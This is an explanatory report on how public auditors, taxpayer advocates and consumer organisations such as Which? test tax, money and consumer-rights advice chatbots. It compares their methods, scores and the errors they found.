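# How ombudsmen, regulators and consumer organisations test AI advice chatbots

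## What does it mean to test an AI adviser as a customer would?

In a mystery-shopper test, someone uses a service as an ordinary customer would, without saying that they are testing it, and assesses the response. Companies have long run such tests on their own shops and call centres, and public authorities have run them on the businesses and agencies they oversee. Ombudsmen, regulators, public auditors and consumer organisations now do the same with AI chatbots. They ask questions that a taxpayer, borrower, patient or voter might ask, and compare the replies with the law or official guidance.

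Ombudsmen, regulators and consumer organisations have reason to test AI chatbots as a customer would, because people already take advice from them. In April 2026 the research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 people with bank accounts for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research* reports that 16% used AI for at least one personal finance task. Someone in the UK who loses money on the advice of a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT has no formal route to redress, but only 40% of those surveyed knew this. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 41% believed they had at least one protection that does not exist, such as the right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

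### From call centres to banks

The British Market Research Society's *Mystery Shopping Research Guidelines* (2013) distinguish mystery shopping from other research because the evaluator does not declare his or her presence and the person serving takes the contact for a normal one. Douglas, in *Mystery Shoppers*, dates the practice to the 1940s and classes it as a form of concealed observation. Its appeal is that a shopper with a checklist collects facts instead of the recollections a customer gives in a survey a week later. Douglas also lists weaknesses. Shoppers forget things before they write their notes, staff try to spot them, the service they get can depend on their sex or clothes, and a single visit may not be typical.

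Public auditors were testing tax advice this way by the 1970s. In the spring of 1986, staff of the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, posed as taxpayers and rang the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) 1,280 times. It was their fourth such test since 1978. For GAO's *Tax Administration* (1986), they used a fixed list of 21 questions, a random schedule for asking them, and an answer key set in advance, which IRS officials had reviewed and accepted.

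Of the 1,165 calls that got through, 83% ended in a correct answer. But GAO had given credit when the IRS employee spoke only in general terms or just named a form to read. When it stopped counting those replies as correct, the figure fell to 63%. Accuracy also ranged from 36% on a gift tax question to 98% on the easiest one, so the overall score depended heavily on the choice of questions. In 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IRS Error Rate Disputed, Held to Be 40%*, GAO and the IRS argued before a congressional panel about how to mark test calls that the IRS's own staff were making. GAO put the error rate at 40% and the IRS put it at 31%, because they disagreed about whether an incomplete answer could be correct.

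Investment advice is harder to assess than tax advice because the right answer depends on who is asking. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, faced this problem when it sent mystery shoppers to six large retail banking firms in 2012. For the FSA's *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013), the market research company GfK recruited volunteers from its panel without telling them who the client was. Each volunteer asked for advice on investing £30,000 to £40,000, in most cases for at least five years. They had no other script and answered the adviser's questions based on their own finances. They recorded the whole meeting and did not buy anything. Nobody could visit the same firm twice. The FSA then assessed the recordings and paperwork from 231 visits against its rules.

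It judged the advice unsuitable in 11% of the visits. In a further 15%, it could not tell whether the advice was good or bad because the adviser had asked for too little information. One adviser recommended an investment fund to a customer who owed around £9,000 on credit cards and was making only the minimum payments. With the recordings, it could also compare what advisers heard with what they wrote down, which an inspector with only the bank's files could not do. One customer wanted her money back after three years to pay for a holiday, but the adviser wrote in the report that she aimed to invest for at least five.

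The firms agreed to retrain advisers and review past sales, and the regulator opened an enforcement investigation into one of them. The FSA had last published an exercise of this kind in 2008, on payment protection insurance. The method remained uncommon among bank regulators elsewhere in Europe. The EBA (2021), the EU's banking authority, collected only 14 exercises from national authorities, eight of them on everyday banking products.

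For the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors tested both the tax agency's telephone agents and its chatbot. They made 167 calls between February and May 2025. Agents answered general questions about individual tax accurately only 17% of the time, although the agency had reported accuracy above 87% every year since 2019. The two figures cover different calls, because the auditors asked only general questions, which make up about a fifth of what agents answer. In a sample of recorded calls, agents did far better on questions about the caller's own account. But the auditors found that the agency's internal quality reviewers had overlooked wrong and incomplete answers. The auditors also put six tax questions to Charlie, the chatbot on the agency's website, and to publicly available AI tools.

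### What changes when the adviser is software

Covert testing is easier with a chatbot than with human advisers. The FSA needed recruits with suitable finances and recording equipment, whereas a chatbot tester needs an ordinary account and a question worded as a customer would word it. Several of the weaknesses on Douglas's list no longer apply, since the transcript replaces the shopper's memory and there is no clerk to be swayed by clothes. The ethical objection that staff never agreed to covert observation is also much weaker. The company that runs the chatbot could still recognise a test from a question phrased like an exam item, or from hundreds of identical messages sent by one account.

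Questions are also easier to repeat with a chatbot. GAO needed 32 days of telephoning to ask each of its questions about 60 times on average. A tester can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, and has good reason to, because the answer may differ each time. A chatbot that generates its own text usually builds the reply piece by piece, choosing each piece partly by chance, so two people who type the same words can get different advice. If it gets a question wrong one time in ten, a tester who asks only once has a 90% chance of missing the error.

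Earlier messages can also affect a chatbot's answers. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, uses a person's previous messages as context for new questions. In *About GOV.UK Chat*, the government advises users to clear those messages before changing the subject, to get more accurate answers. A tester who asks a list of questions in one long conversation may therefore get different answers from one who opens a new chat for each question.

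The FSA's shoppers brought their own finances. Chatbot testers can instead write a tester profile, an invented person with stated circumstances or opinions, and they have to decide how much of it to reveal and when. In 15% of the FSA's visits, the fault lay in what the adviser failed to ask. A tester who puts every relevant fact into one question cannot find that fault in a chatbot. If testers hold facts back, they must decide beforehand whether the best reply would be an answer with conditions or a question in return.

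A flaw in a chatbot can affect everyone who asks about the subject, so it is more worth finding than a careless adviser who misleads the customers of one branch. But the operator can also change the chatbot for everyone overnight, and the published test result would then no longer describe the chatbot that customers are using.

### Scripted, document-based and general-purpose chatbots

Products called chatbots fail in different ways, so a tester has to know which kind they are testing.

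A scripted chatbot returns prewritten answers chosen by menus or keywords, so it cannot invent a rule. One example was Charlie, which the Saskatoon radio station CKOM reported that the Canada Revenue Agency had replaced with a chatbot that writes its own replies. The new chatbot handles general tax questions around the clock, according to the agency's *CRA's online chat services*. A scripted chatbot goes wrong when it has no answer to the question, picks the wrong one, or gives one too short to help. Testers learn little by repeating a question word for word, but they may learn more by rephrasing it.

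Other chatbots, such as GOV.UK Chat, generate text but answer from one organisation's own pages. In two pilots, described in the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions on matters such as tax, benefits and visas. In May 2026 the government opened it to users of its mobile app. It draws on some 80,000 pages of official guidance and links to the pages behind each answer. *New GOV.UK chatbot*, a guide from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), contrasts this with AI tools that take their information from the whole internet. Restricting the sources reduces errors but does not eliminate them. The government warns users that AI tools can state false information with confidence. Such a chatbot can also pick the wrong page or omit a condition from the right one, and it has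 no source for questions the guidance does not cover.

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, answers questions on any subject. It relies on what it learned in training and often on a live web search. No single set of pages defines what it should say, so the tester has to build the answer key from the law or expert opinion. The chatbot may also apply another country's rules or outdated ones.

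### The model and the product around it

A generative chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The public uses the model only as part of a deployed system, which also includes hidden instructions, search tools, filters and an interface.

GOV.UK Chat shows how much the software around a model affects its answers. According to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a question router first sorts each message by what the user seems to want, so "Hi, how are you?" counts as a greeting. The software then picks a way of responding from a fixed set. For a question about government services, a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) tells the model to base its answer only on GOV.UK guidance and to write in the website's style. The developers say their work on this stage significantly improved factual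 accuracy.

The model that carries out those instructions is the same one that Anthropic uses in its own chatbot, Claude. A taxpayer who asks both products the same question may well get different answers, because each gives the model different instructions and sources. A product can also keep its name while its model changes. GOV.UK Chat first ran on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude's, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. The Government of Canada (2025) designed its AI Answers service to work with any model; in trials, the service ran on OpenAI's GPT 4.1, with separate prompts for ten government institutions.

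Laboratory evaluations test a model under controlled conditions, usually without the product around it, so their scores cannot settle how well a given chatbot advises its users. A mystery-shopper test covers the whole system but seldom reveals which part of it failed. A poor answer may come from a bad instruction or a failed search rather than from the model.

### Who does the testing

Operators test their own chatbots. The British government's internal accuracy score for GOV.UK Chat rose from 76% to 90% during development, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. The Government of Canada reports 96.7% for the latest of its three trials. Experts evaluated about 30% of the questions across all three. These figures are useful, but the people who chose and applied the standard also built the product, and the history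 of the tax helplines gives some reason to want a second opinion, which four kinds of outside body can provide.

An ombudsman handles complaints about a public body or an industry and recommends remedies, usually without the power to impose them. An ombudsman can learn from complaints where advice is going wrong before anyone has run a test.

A public auditor, such as an auditor general or an inspector general, examines government bodies and reports to the legislature or the government. Canada's Auditor General judges how well an agency carries out a policy but does not comment on whether the policy is good. Public auditors would therefore normally test the government's own chatbot, though the Canadian auditors also tried public AI tools for comparison.

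A regulator supervises the firms in an industry and can usually enforce rules against them, within limits set by statute. Bank regulators told the EBA that they had published reports on their mystery-shopping results without identifying the firms.

A consumer organisation is a private body, usually non-profit, that tests products for buyers and campaigns on their behalf. It has no state powers of investigation, but it hardly needs them to test a public chatbot, since anyone can open an account and ask questions.

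Newspapers and academics run similar tests, and public bodies sometimes repeat their results. So a warning from a regulator or ombudsman may be based on a test that someone else ran and marked.

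## What have public auditors and taxpayer advocates found about tax chatbots?

Public auditors in Canada and the United States have each tested their tax agency's scripted chatbot and found that it often failed its users. Most of what outsiders know about generative tax chatbots comes from newspapers and from the agencies and companies that run them, and one official warning to taxpayers is based on a newspaper's test.

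### Six questions for Charlie

The chatbot test was a small part of a long audit of telephone service. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada examined whether the Canada Revenue Agency's eight contact centres gave callers accurate, timely information. Its auditors placed 150 calls to the general lines and 17 to lines for the northern territories. They asked about individual taxes, benefits and business taxes, and no question required an agent to open a taxpayer's file.

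The auditors took two questions from each area for their chatbot test. Charlie, the agency's scripted chatbot, answered two of the six correctly, and the publicly available AI tools answered five correctly. Charlie's replies tended to be brief and gave little context.

Six questions are too few to give a reliable percentage for either Charlie or the public tools. The auditors did not name the public tools, say how many they tried, or make clear whether each tool got five questions right or the group did so between them. They also did not publish the questions, so nobody else can repeat the test. Still, the public tools must have got at least three questions right that Charlie got wrong.

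Anthony Housefather, a Liberal MP, asked the Auditor General, Karen Hogan, how Charlie, a chatbot built for the Canada Revenue Agency, could do worse than one that anybody can use (Nardi, 2025, *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, National Post). Charlie probably did worse partly because it had no suitable prewritten reply to some of the questions, while the public tools may have been able to search the agency's own web pages.

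The public tools' score of five out of six and the human agents' 17% do not show that AI gives better tax advice than the helpline. The 17% covers only individual tax, and agents did much better on benefits and business tax. The auditors also do not say whether they asked the agents the same six questions.

### How one helpline scored 17%, 50% and 87%

The agents' results matter for chatbot tests because they show how much a score depends on the choice of questions and the marking. Besides making their own calls, the auditors listened to 153 recordings of real ones, 51 from each area. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada marked both sets for accuracy and for completeness:

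| Area | Auditors' own calls (accurate / complete) | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls, account questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% / 17% | 50% / 38% | 93% / 86% |
| Benefits | 56% / 33% | 89% / 89% | 98% / 90% |
| Business taxes | 54% / 31% | 80% / 80% | 71% / 61% |

The mix of calls accounts for most of the gap between the auditors' 17% and the agency's own figure of more than 87%. Account questions, such as why a caller cannot log in, make up about 80% of calls. If agents answer 93% of these accurately and 17% of the rest, their overall accuracy is about 78%. If they answer 50% of the rest accurately, as in the recordings, it is about 84%.

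Lenient marking explains less of the gap. The auditors re-marked 51 calls that the agency's quality evaluators had already assessed. For individual tax, the evaluators had rated 87% of the calls accurate and complete, and the auditors rated 84% accurate. If the sample included 31 individual-tax calls, which would fit the published percentages, the difference is one call. But the evaluators were much too generous about completeness. They had passed every business-tax call in the sample, and the auditors found half of them incomplete. In one call, the evaluator had checked only one answer and marked the call accurate, although the agent's other answers were wrong.

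The remaining difference is between 17% and 50%, both for general questions about individual tax. It may partly reflect the easy requests in the recordings, such as how to contact another part of the agency, whereas the auditors asked only about tax. The 50% may also be based on very few calls, about ten if a fifth of the 51 individual-tax recordings contained general questions.

The way the auditors scored a call with several questions could matter just as much. They report asking "a maximum of 5 questions" during their calls, but don't say whether one wrong answer made the whole call inaccurate. If it did, an agent who gets each question right 70% of the time would be scored as accurate on only 17% of five-question calls. The auditors may have used a different rule, but this one would give a mediocre adviser a terrible score. Testers who ask a chatbot five questions in one conversation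 also have to decide whether one wrong answer makes the whole conversation inaccurate.

The agency accepted the findings but disputed the impression they gave. In its opening remarks to Parliament's public accounts committee, published with briefing notes in Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), it called the 167 calls a small sample. It also described them all as enquiries from individuals, but they included calls about business tax and benefits, so the 17% comes from a smaller sample than the agency suggested. The agency claimed 94% accuracy on account questions and said the Auditor General had confirmed this. The auditors' figures support this for individual tax and benefits, but accuracy was only 71% for business tax.

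The agency also gave its agents little reason to be accurate. Accuracy and completeness together made up 9% of an agent's performance score, while call length and keeping to the schedule made up 45%. In 2024–25 the agency spent over 130,000 hours evaluating calls and 2,200 hours on the coaching, feedback and training that followed. The auditors found no sign that anyone went back to callers to correct the wrong answers evaluators caught.

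### The chatbot that replaced Charlie

The auditors' score for Charlie was out of date soon after they published it. The Canada Revenue Agency had begun a trial of a generative chatbot on 24 March 2025, according to The Anchor, a Canadian news site. The agency counted 1.5 million questions to it between April and August. In November, the month after the audit appeared, the agency expanded the chatbot's sources from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000 and, according to Nardi, upgraded Charlie to the generative version.

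The headline of Nardi's December article described Charlie as a new chatbot that is wrong most of the time. That claim was based on four wrong answers, all from the old scripted version. But Nardi also cited the agency's own figures, from documents it had just given to Parliament. The agency had spent more than 18 million Canadian dollars on Charlie since 2018–19, most of it on salaries, and people had asked Charlie over 18 million questions. For a time the chatbot's "accuracy threshold" was 70%, which Nardi takes to mean that it gave the agency's testers a wrong answer 30% of the time.

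The agency reported that the generative version was "approximately 90%" accurate in tests before release, but Nardi does not give the number of questions or the marking rule. The agency told Parliament that it could not determine precisely how many of the chatbot's answers to taxpayers since then were correct without reviewing every transcript. A random sample would not give the exact number, but it would give a good estimate, and the agency already has people who assess more than 130,000 telephone calls a year. Another federal team measured accuracy for AI Answers, and the Government of Canada published a figure for each of that chatbot's three trials, the largest of which had 3,222 questions.

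Users asked the tax chatbot more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026, most of the filing season, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). If it was as accurate as in the pre-release tests, it answered about 66,000 of them wrongly.

The agency is also steering general tax questions, which its agents handled worst, towards the chatbot. Its response to the audit said the expanded chatbot would support these questions and leave agents free for more complex ones. Anatoliy Gruzd, who holds a Canada Research Chair in privacy-preserving digital technologies, objected that the agency should get its human advice right before relying on AI. The Anchor quotes him as warning that a machine would repeat or amplify the agents' errors. That seems doubtful for this chatbot, which draws on the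 government's web pages and not on what agents say. But if agents make mistakes because the published guidance is unclear, the chatbot could well make mistakes on the same questions.

The Canada Revenue Agency warns on its chat page that the answers may not be fully accurate and that people use them at their own risk. The agency can cancel penalties and interest caused by its incorrect information, but it decides case by case. It says it does not store chat histories, so a taxpayer who blamed the chatbot would probably need a saved copy of the answer.

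There is little independent evidence on the new chatbot. AllMind's *Can you trust the CRA's AI-powered chatbot?*, a summary on an investment research site, describes a press test in which the tax expert Joseph Devaney assessed nine conversations. He found one plainly wrong answer and noted that the chatbot handled vague questions poorly, such as those about reporting requirements for bare trusts, a simple kind of trust. One error in nine is consistent with the agency's 90% figure, but also with a much lower one. No public auditor or ombudsman is known to have tested the generative version.

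### An inspector general follows the script

The American audit tested a narrower product more thoroughly. The chatbot belongs to the part of the IRS that collects overdue tax and missing returns. Since December 2021 it has offered prewritten answers in English and Spanish, which users reach mostly by choosing from menus. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, an auditor independent of the IRS, tested it in March 2025 and published the results in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026).

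A scripted chatbot has a limited number of paths, so a tester can follow them one by one. The auditors followed 206 paths, each from the opening menu to the closing survey, and found 29 responses that the IRS could improve. Some led to broken links, and another offered a form to download but no instructions for filling it in. The auditors reported a rate of 14%, which is the 29 responses divided by the 206 paths. A path can contain several responses, so the share of responses that could be improved is probably lower.

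The chatbot did far worse when the auditors typed terms into its search box, failing on 44 of 53 (83%). For "Debit Card" and "Tax Pro Account" it showed the opening menu again, and for some other terms it displayed computer code. The auditors also counted a reply as a failure if it sent the taxpayer to another page to do more research. The Spanish version had no search box.

The inspector general counted every insufficient response, without saying how many were false, whereas the Canadian auditors checked whether answers were accurate. The 83% failure rate is a serious fault in the service, but it does not mean that the chatbot misinformed people 83% of the time. The difference matters because a taxpayer who gets the opening menu again knows that the chatbot has not helped and can try elsewhere, while one who gets a confident wrong answer may act on it.

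The IRS knew little of this because it had no performance measures for its chatbot or for the live chats with staff that can follow. At the end of a session, the chatbot asked users whether the information had helped and thanked them for feedback that it said would improve the service, but IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the replies. The statistics the IRS did keep were unreliable, and at one point showed an employee handling 603 live chats at once.

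The inspector general published the audit on 15 June 2026, fifteen months after the tests. The auditors had already reported the chatbot's faults to the responsible IRS director in June 2025. The IRS agreed with all nine recommendations. It says it has corrected the broken links and the insufficient search responses, and has asked its supplier to add a search box in Spanish. The auditors attribute the account of these corrections to the IRS and describe no second test.

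The delay in publication did little to hold up repairs, but chatbot users had no public warning for over a year, and the figures eventually published described faults the IRS said it had fixed. A test of a scripted chatbot stays useful until someone edits the answers, but in fifteen months the operator of a generative chatbot may have changed the model, the instructions and the sources. Auditors could publish the test date and a short list of faults as soon as they have told the agency, and publish the full report later.

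The IRS chatbot is likely to remain scripted for some time. Officials told the auditors that the agency's AI strategy was on hold indefinitely while the Treasury drew up a new one.

### A warning that rested on a newspaper column

Americans who want an AI-generated answer about their taxes have to look outside the IRS, often to companies that sell tax software. In June 2024 the National Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, warned people not to rely solely on those companies' chatbots. Collins heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that, like an ombudsman, helps taxpayers in disputes with the agency. The service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* cites what the office called an informal review by the Washington Post, in which two leading companies' chatbots answered 16 complex tax questions and were inaccurate or irrelevant up to half the time.

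The newspaper's technology columnist, Geoffrey Fowler, had run that test on TurboTax's Intuit Assist and H&R Block's AI Tax Assist. Beverly Goodman, a tax manager at a wealth management firm, helped assess the answers. One question was where a California family's daughter should file if she was going to college in Arizona. According to The Trusted Professional's *Tech Columnist*, she needs to file in Arizona only if she earns money there. H&R Block's chatbot said she had to file in both states. TurboTax's gave irrelevant information about credits and filing extensions.

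The companies explained the errors differently. Intuit, which owns TurboTax, said its chatbot had been taking answers first from an older help system, and changed it to use a more advanced search. When Fowler retested it, he got many more correct answers, but a quarter of the replies still contained irrelevant information. The Advocate's office mentions only the first round of tests, saying the chatbots went wrong when "initially" asked.

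H&R Block blamed the questions, which it said lacked the specificity and clarity that AI needs. Its own experts got more accurate answers when they rephrased the questions its chatbot had failed or asked them during the software's guided interview. This suggests that the system could often produce the right answer. But the experts knew the right answers, so they could tell when a rewording had worked. A customer who needs to ask cannot do that, so it is fair to test the first answer to a plainly worded question.

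Both companies also said that their customers were not reporting the problem. H&R Block told Shaw, in *Do Not 'Solely Rely' on AI Tax Advice, Says Taxpayer Advocate*, that its evaluation of customer conversations did not suggest a significant number of wrong or irrelevant answers, and Intuit made a similar point to another trade publication. A lack of complaints is weak evidence, since people who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain. H&R Block's review of conversations could be better evidence, but the company's statement included no error rate or sample size. Both companies guarantee the accuracy of the finished return and offer help in an audit, which limits what a customer can lose by trusting the chatbot.

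The Advocate's advice to check AI answers was sensible. The 16 test questions were enough to show that the chatbots made errors a taxpayer could encounter, but not how often the products go wrong today. The office's page, last updated in January 2026, described the test as "recent", although it was well over a year old by then.

### Have tax ombudsmen run tests of their own?

No tax ombudsman in Canada, Australia or the United States is known to have tested a chatbot. The US Taxpayer Advocate's updated page still relies on the Washington Post. In Canada, the Office of the Taxpayers' Ombudsperson's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) cites the Auditor General's 17% figure and includes no chatbot test. Its only recommendation about AI is that the revenue agency's strategy should meet the needs of vulnerable people and treat them fairly.

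The Canadian office had reason to examine the tax agency's chatbot. It received 3,558 complaints in the year to March 2026, 27% more than the year before, and wrong, incomplete or unclear information from telephone agents was among the most prominent concerns. The office already examines the agency's other online tools much as a customer would. For example, its staff tried the page that estimates processing times and found that it lacks the questions needed to tell whether the estimate applies to the user. They could examine the chatbot in the same way, without special powers or access to taxpayers' files.

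On the day the annual report came out, the Ombudsperson, François Boileau, said the agency could make better use of AI chatbots to answer questions online, according to The Canadian Press' *Watchdog says tax code is 'completely nuts' and calls for simplification, automation* (2026). He wanted people to keep making the decisions on taxpayers' accounts. But at the time, the agency had published no accuracy figure for its chatbot's answers to the public.

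### From answering questions to preparing a return

Newspapers have meanwhile moved on to harder tasks. In March 2026 the New York Times asked four general-purpose chatbots, Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to work out federal income tax returns for eight fictional taxpayers. The newspaper ran the test itself, with no public body involved. The cases came from a tax-filing service's training materials, so the reporter, Stuart Thompson, did not have to invent realistic ones. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted the article as *A word to the wise* (2026).

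The four chatbots missed the correct refund or tax bill by an average of about $2,000, according to the extract in Low (2026). They got some calculations wrong even when Thompson supplied all the forms they needed to fill in. Landymore reports in *Using AI to Do Your Taxes Is Likely to Backfire Spectacularly* that all four had trouble choosing and completing the right forms.

An average error in dollars shows taxpayers what is at stake better than a percentage of correct answers does. But a few huge errors among the 32 results (four chatbots, eight cases each) could produce the same average as many moderate ones. The average also does not distinguish between a chatbot that overstates a refund, which the taxpayer may have to repay, and one that makes the taxpayer pay too much.

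The result also doesn't contradict the public tools' score of five out of six in Canada. Those tools answered separate questions, whereas a tax return requires a long series of connected steps, and one early mistake can make the total wrong. NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, a test by a personal finance company, suggests a similar difference. Three of its staff each put the same seven questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Three of the questions came from an IRS practice quiz for tax professionals and had a single correct answer.

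The chatbots got a lot right, especially when the answer was clear-cut. But they gave inconsistent answers when testers repeated a question, and they made assumptions about who was asking and what that person wanted. The Canadian auditors could not have detected the inconsistency if they asked each of their six questions only once.

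## What have consumer organisations found about money and consumer-rights advice?

Consumer organisations have asked chatbots more questions than the tax auditors did, on a wider range of subjects, and they mark the answers for more than accuracy. The most detailed tests come from Which?, a British non-profit organisation that sells memberships and runs money and legal helplines. It tested AI tools on everyday questions in September 2025 and only on money questions in 2026. The best tool in each test scored only about 70%, and some of the wrong answers could have cost a customer money.

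### Forty questions for six tools

For its 2025 test, published that November, Which? put 40 common questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, Perplexity and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The questions covered four areas: money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Researchers used a UK internet address and reset the test computer to the same clean state between runs, so that earlier questions could not affect later answers. This was a mystery-shopper test, because the researchers used the same products as the public, although Which? describes the setup as "lab conditions".

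Which? experts, including some from its helplines, marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. For ethical responsibility, they looked for clear warnings, such as advice to see a doctor before acting on a health answer. Which? combined the marks into an overall score out of 100. Perplexity scored 71%, AI Overviews 70%, Gemini 69%, Copilot 68%, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%. The top four scores are so close that 40 questions are too few to rank them.

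A score of 71% is an average of grades, not the share of answers that were right. An answer with a wrong figure can still get many of its marks for being clear and relevant. Perplexity scored 72% for accuracy alone, according to Greenberg's *UK Consumers Trust AI Search, But Should They?*, but that is also an average. Ten answers with one small error each could score about the same as seven perfect answers and three useless ones, though the useless ones would leave customers much worse off.

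The score for AI Overviews calls for more caution than the others. Google showed an overview for only 28 of the 40 questions, so Which? scaled up the result and considers it comparable with the rest. The comparison is fair only if the other 12 questions were about as hard as those 28, but Google may well show overviews mostly where the web offers a ready answer.

Which? also had Yonder survey 4,189 UK adults. About half said they used AI to search the web, and 47% of those users trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. One in six relied on AI for financial advice and one in eight for legal advice. ChatGPT, the tool they used most, came second from bottom in the test.

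### The £25,000 allowance

One of the questions contained a deliberate mistake: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA is a British tax-free savings or investment account, and the annual limit on payments into ISAs was £20,000. In *Can you trust AI?*, written for Which?, Laughlin reports that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the extra £5,000. Laughlin does not say how AI Overviews did.

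A question that includes the wrong ISA allowance tests whether a chatbot will use the right figure when the customer has assumed another one, as well as whether it can produce that figure when asked. Customers who have the rule wrong don't know to ask about it. People remember old limits after the rules change, or mix up two allowances, and a competent human adviser would correct the mistake before discussing where to invest.

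A chatbot can answer a plain question correctly but miss an error planted in another version of it. In March 2026 another Which? writer asked the free version of ChatGPT where to put £25,000, without mentioning an allowance. Jenkin (2026) reports in *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* that it suggested putting £20,000 in a cash ISA and the rest in an ordinary savings account. ChatGPT may therefore have missed the planted error because it accepted the premise, rather than because it lacked the correct limit. But the two answers were six months apart, and OpenAI had updated the product in between. A tester could test this explanation by asking both versions of the question on the same day.

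Planted errors are easy to mark, since the chatbot either corrects the mistake or does not. Tests also need some questions with correct figures, because otherwise a chatbot that disputed every number would get full marks. Which? included one question with a mistake or garbled wording in each of its four areas, but has described only the ISA one. The 228 answers it reviewed amount to one per question for each tool. Meta AI came last overall but caught the ISA error, while Copilot scored 13 points higher and missed it, so one planted error is a poor guide to a tool's general quality.

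### What the wrong answers could cost

Some of the errors would have led customers to pay for something they did not need. When asked "Do I need travel insurance?", ChatGPT said it was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, most of which lies in the EU. The requirement applies only to people travelling on a visa. British holidaymakers do not need a visa, so insurance is optional for them, though it may still be a good idea.

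On delayed and cancelled flights, the tools both overstated and understated passengers' rights. Copilot wrongly told the customer that a full refund was always due. Meta AI got both the time limits and the amounts of compensation wrong. According to Laughlin, all the tools suggested that the airline had to be at fault before it owed compensation. In fact, an airline that blames extraordinary circumstances has to prove them, and may still have to pay if it could reasonably have avoided the delay. An accuracy mark does not distinguish between errors that might lead passengers to waste time on hopeless claims and errors that might deter them from making good ones.

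Some British broadband providers have signed a voluntary code that lets customers leave without penalty if their connection is slower than promised. In their answers to the broadband question, ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Meta AI did not take into account that other providers have not signed it. AI Overviews and Meta AI also told customers that they could leave any contract free of charge. Someone who followed that advice could face an exit fee.

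Gemini's advice on builders is more debatable. When asked what to do about a builder who does a bad job or keeps a deposit, it suggested withholding money. Which? advises against this because it can lead to deadlock and might put the customer in breach of contract. This caution is sound, but it is a judgement about tactics, and another lawyer might rate Gemini's advice more highly. Which? also criticised Gemini for not suggesting that the customer get legal advice before going to the small claims court.

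The testers asked which tax code they should be on and how to claim a tax refund. ChatGPT and Perplexity presented links to paid refund companies alongside the government's free service. Which? says these companies are notorious for high fees, and it has seen reports of some submitting fraudulent claims. Checking only the facts in such an answer would miss this problem, because every sentence could be true and the customer could still end up paying for a free service. Which? had already found similar advertisements in ordinary search results.

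Lipson reports in *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, says AI-written complaints often cite invented laws and rulings and are increasingly causing delays. This evidence concerns people who acted on what a chatbot wrote, but it does not come from a test and includes no error rate.

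Most of the companies responded to Which? by telling customers to check the chatbots' answers. Google pointed to Gemini's reminders to verify information and consult professionals. Microsoft noted that Copilot links to its sources. OpenAI recommended turning on ChatGPT's search tool and said its newest model was its most accurate. Meta did not comment, and Perplexity sent only an automatic acknowledgement.

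OpenAI's suggestion is useful to customers but does not undermine the test. Laughlin says that search options are often off by default, and a mystery shopper should use a product as most customers find it. ChatGPT also seems to have searched the web for at least some of its answers, because it gave links to refund companies and a Reddit discussion.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not supervise general-purpose chatbots, according to its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, but it would probably supervise a tool set up specifically to give financial advice.

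### Fifteen money questions in 2026

For its next test, Which? asked only about personal finance and used the free versions of five tools, leaving out Meta AI. It chose 15 questions on topics that people often search for, including pensions, debt, mortgages and tax. It based the marking partly on HELM, a Stanford University framework for comparing language models. It marked each answer out of 20 on each of five criteria: accuracy, honesty, relevance and usefulness, clarity, and ethical responsibility.

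| Tool | 2025 overall, 40 questions | 2026 overall, 15 money questions | 2026 accuracy | 2026 ethical responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% | 69% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% | 60% |
| AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% | 54% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% | 47% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Every tool scored lower than in 2025, but this does not show that chatbots got worse, because the test had also changed. The questions were different and all about money, and Which? had merged relevance with usefulness and added honesty to the criteria. Perplexity fell from first place to joint last, but the scores do not show whether a change in the product, the questions or the marking caused this.

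Ethical responsibility had a large effect on the 2026 ranking. It accounted for half of Gemini's overall lead of about nine points over Perplexity, and nearly all of the two-point gap between Gemini and Copilot. By contrast, every tool scored 69% for honesty except ChatGPT, which scored 65%. Rewarding warnings makes sense because a warning may stop someone from acting on a wrong answer, but a company could raise its score by adding "consult a professional" to every reply without correcting any figures. Customers can use the accuracy column to see which tool is most often right.

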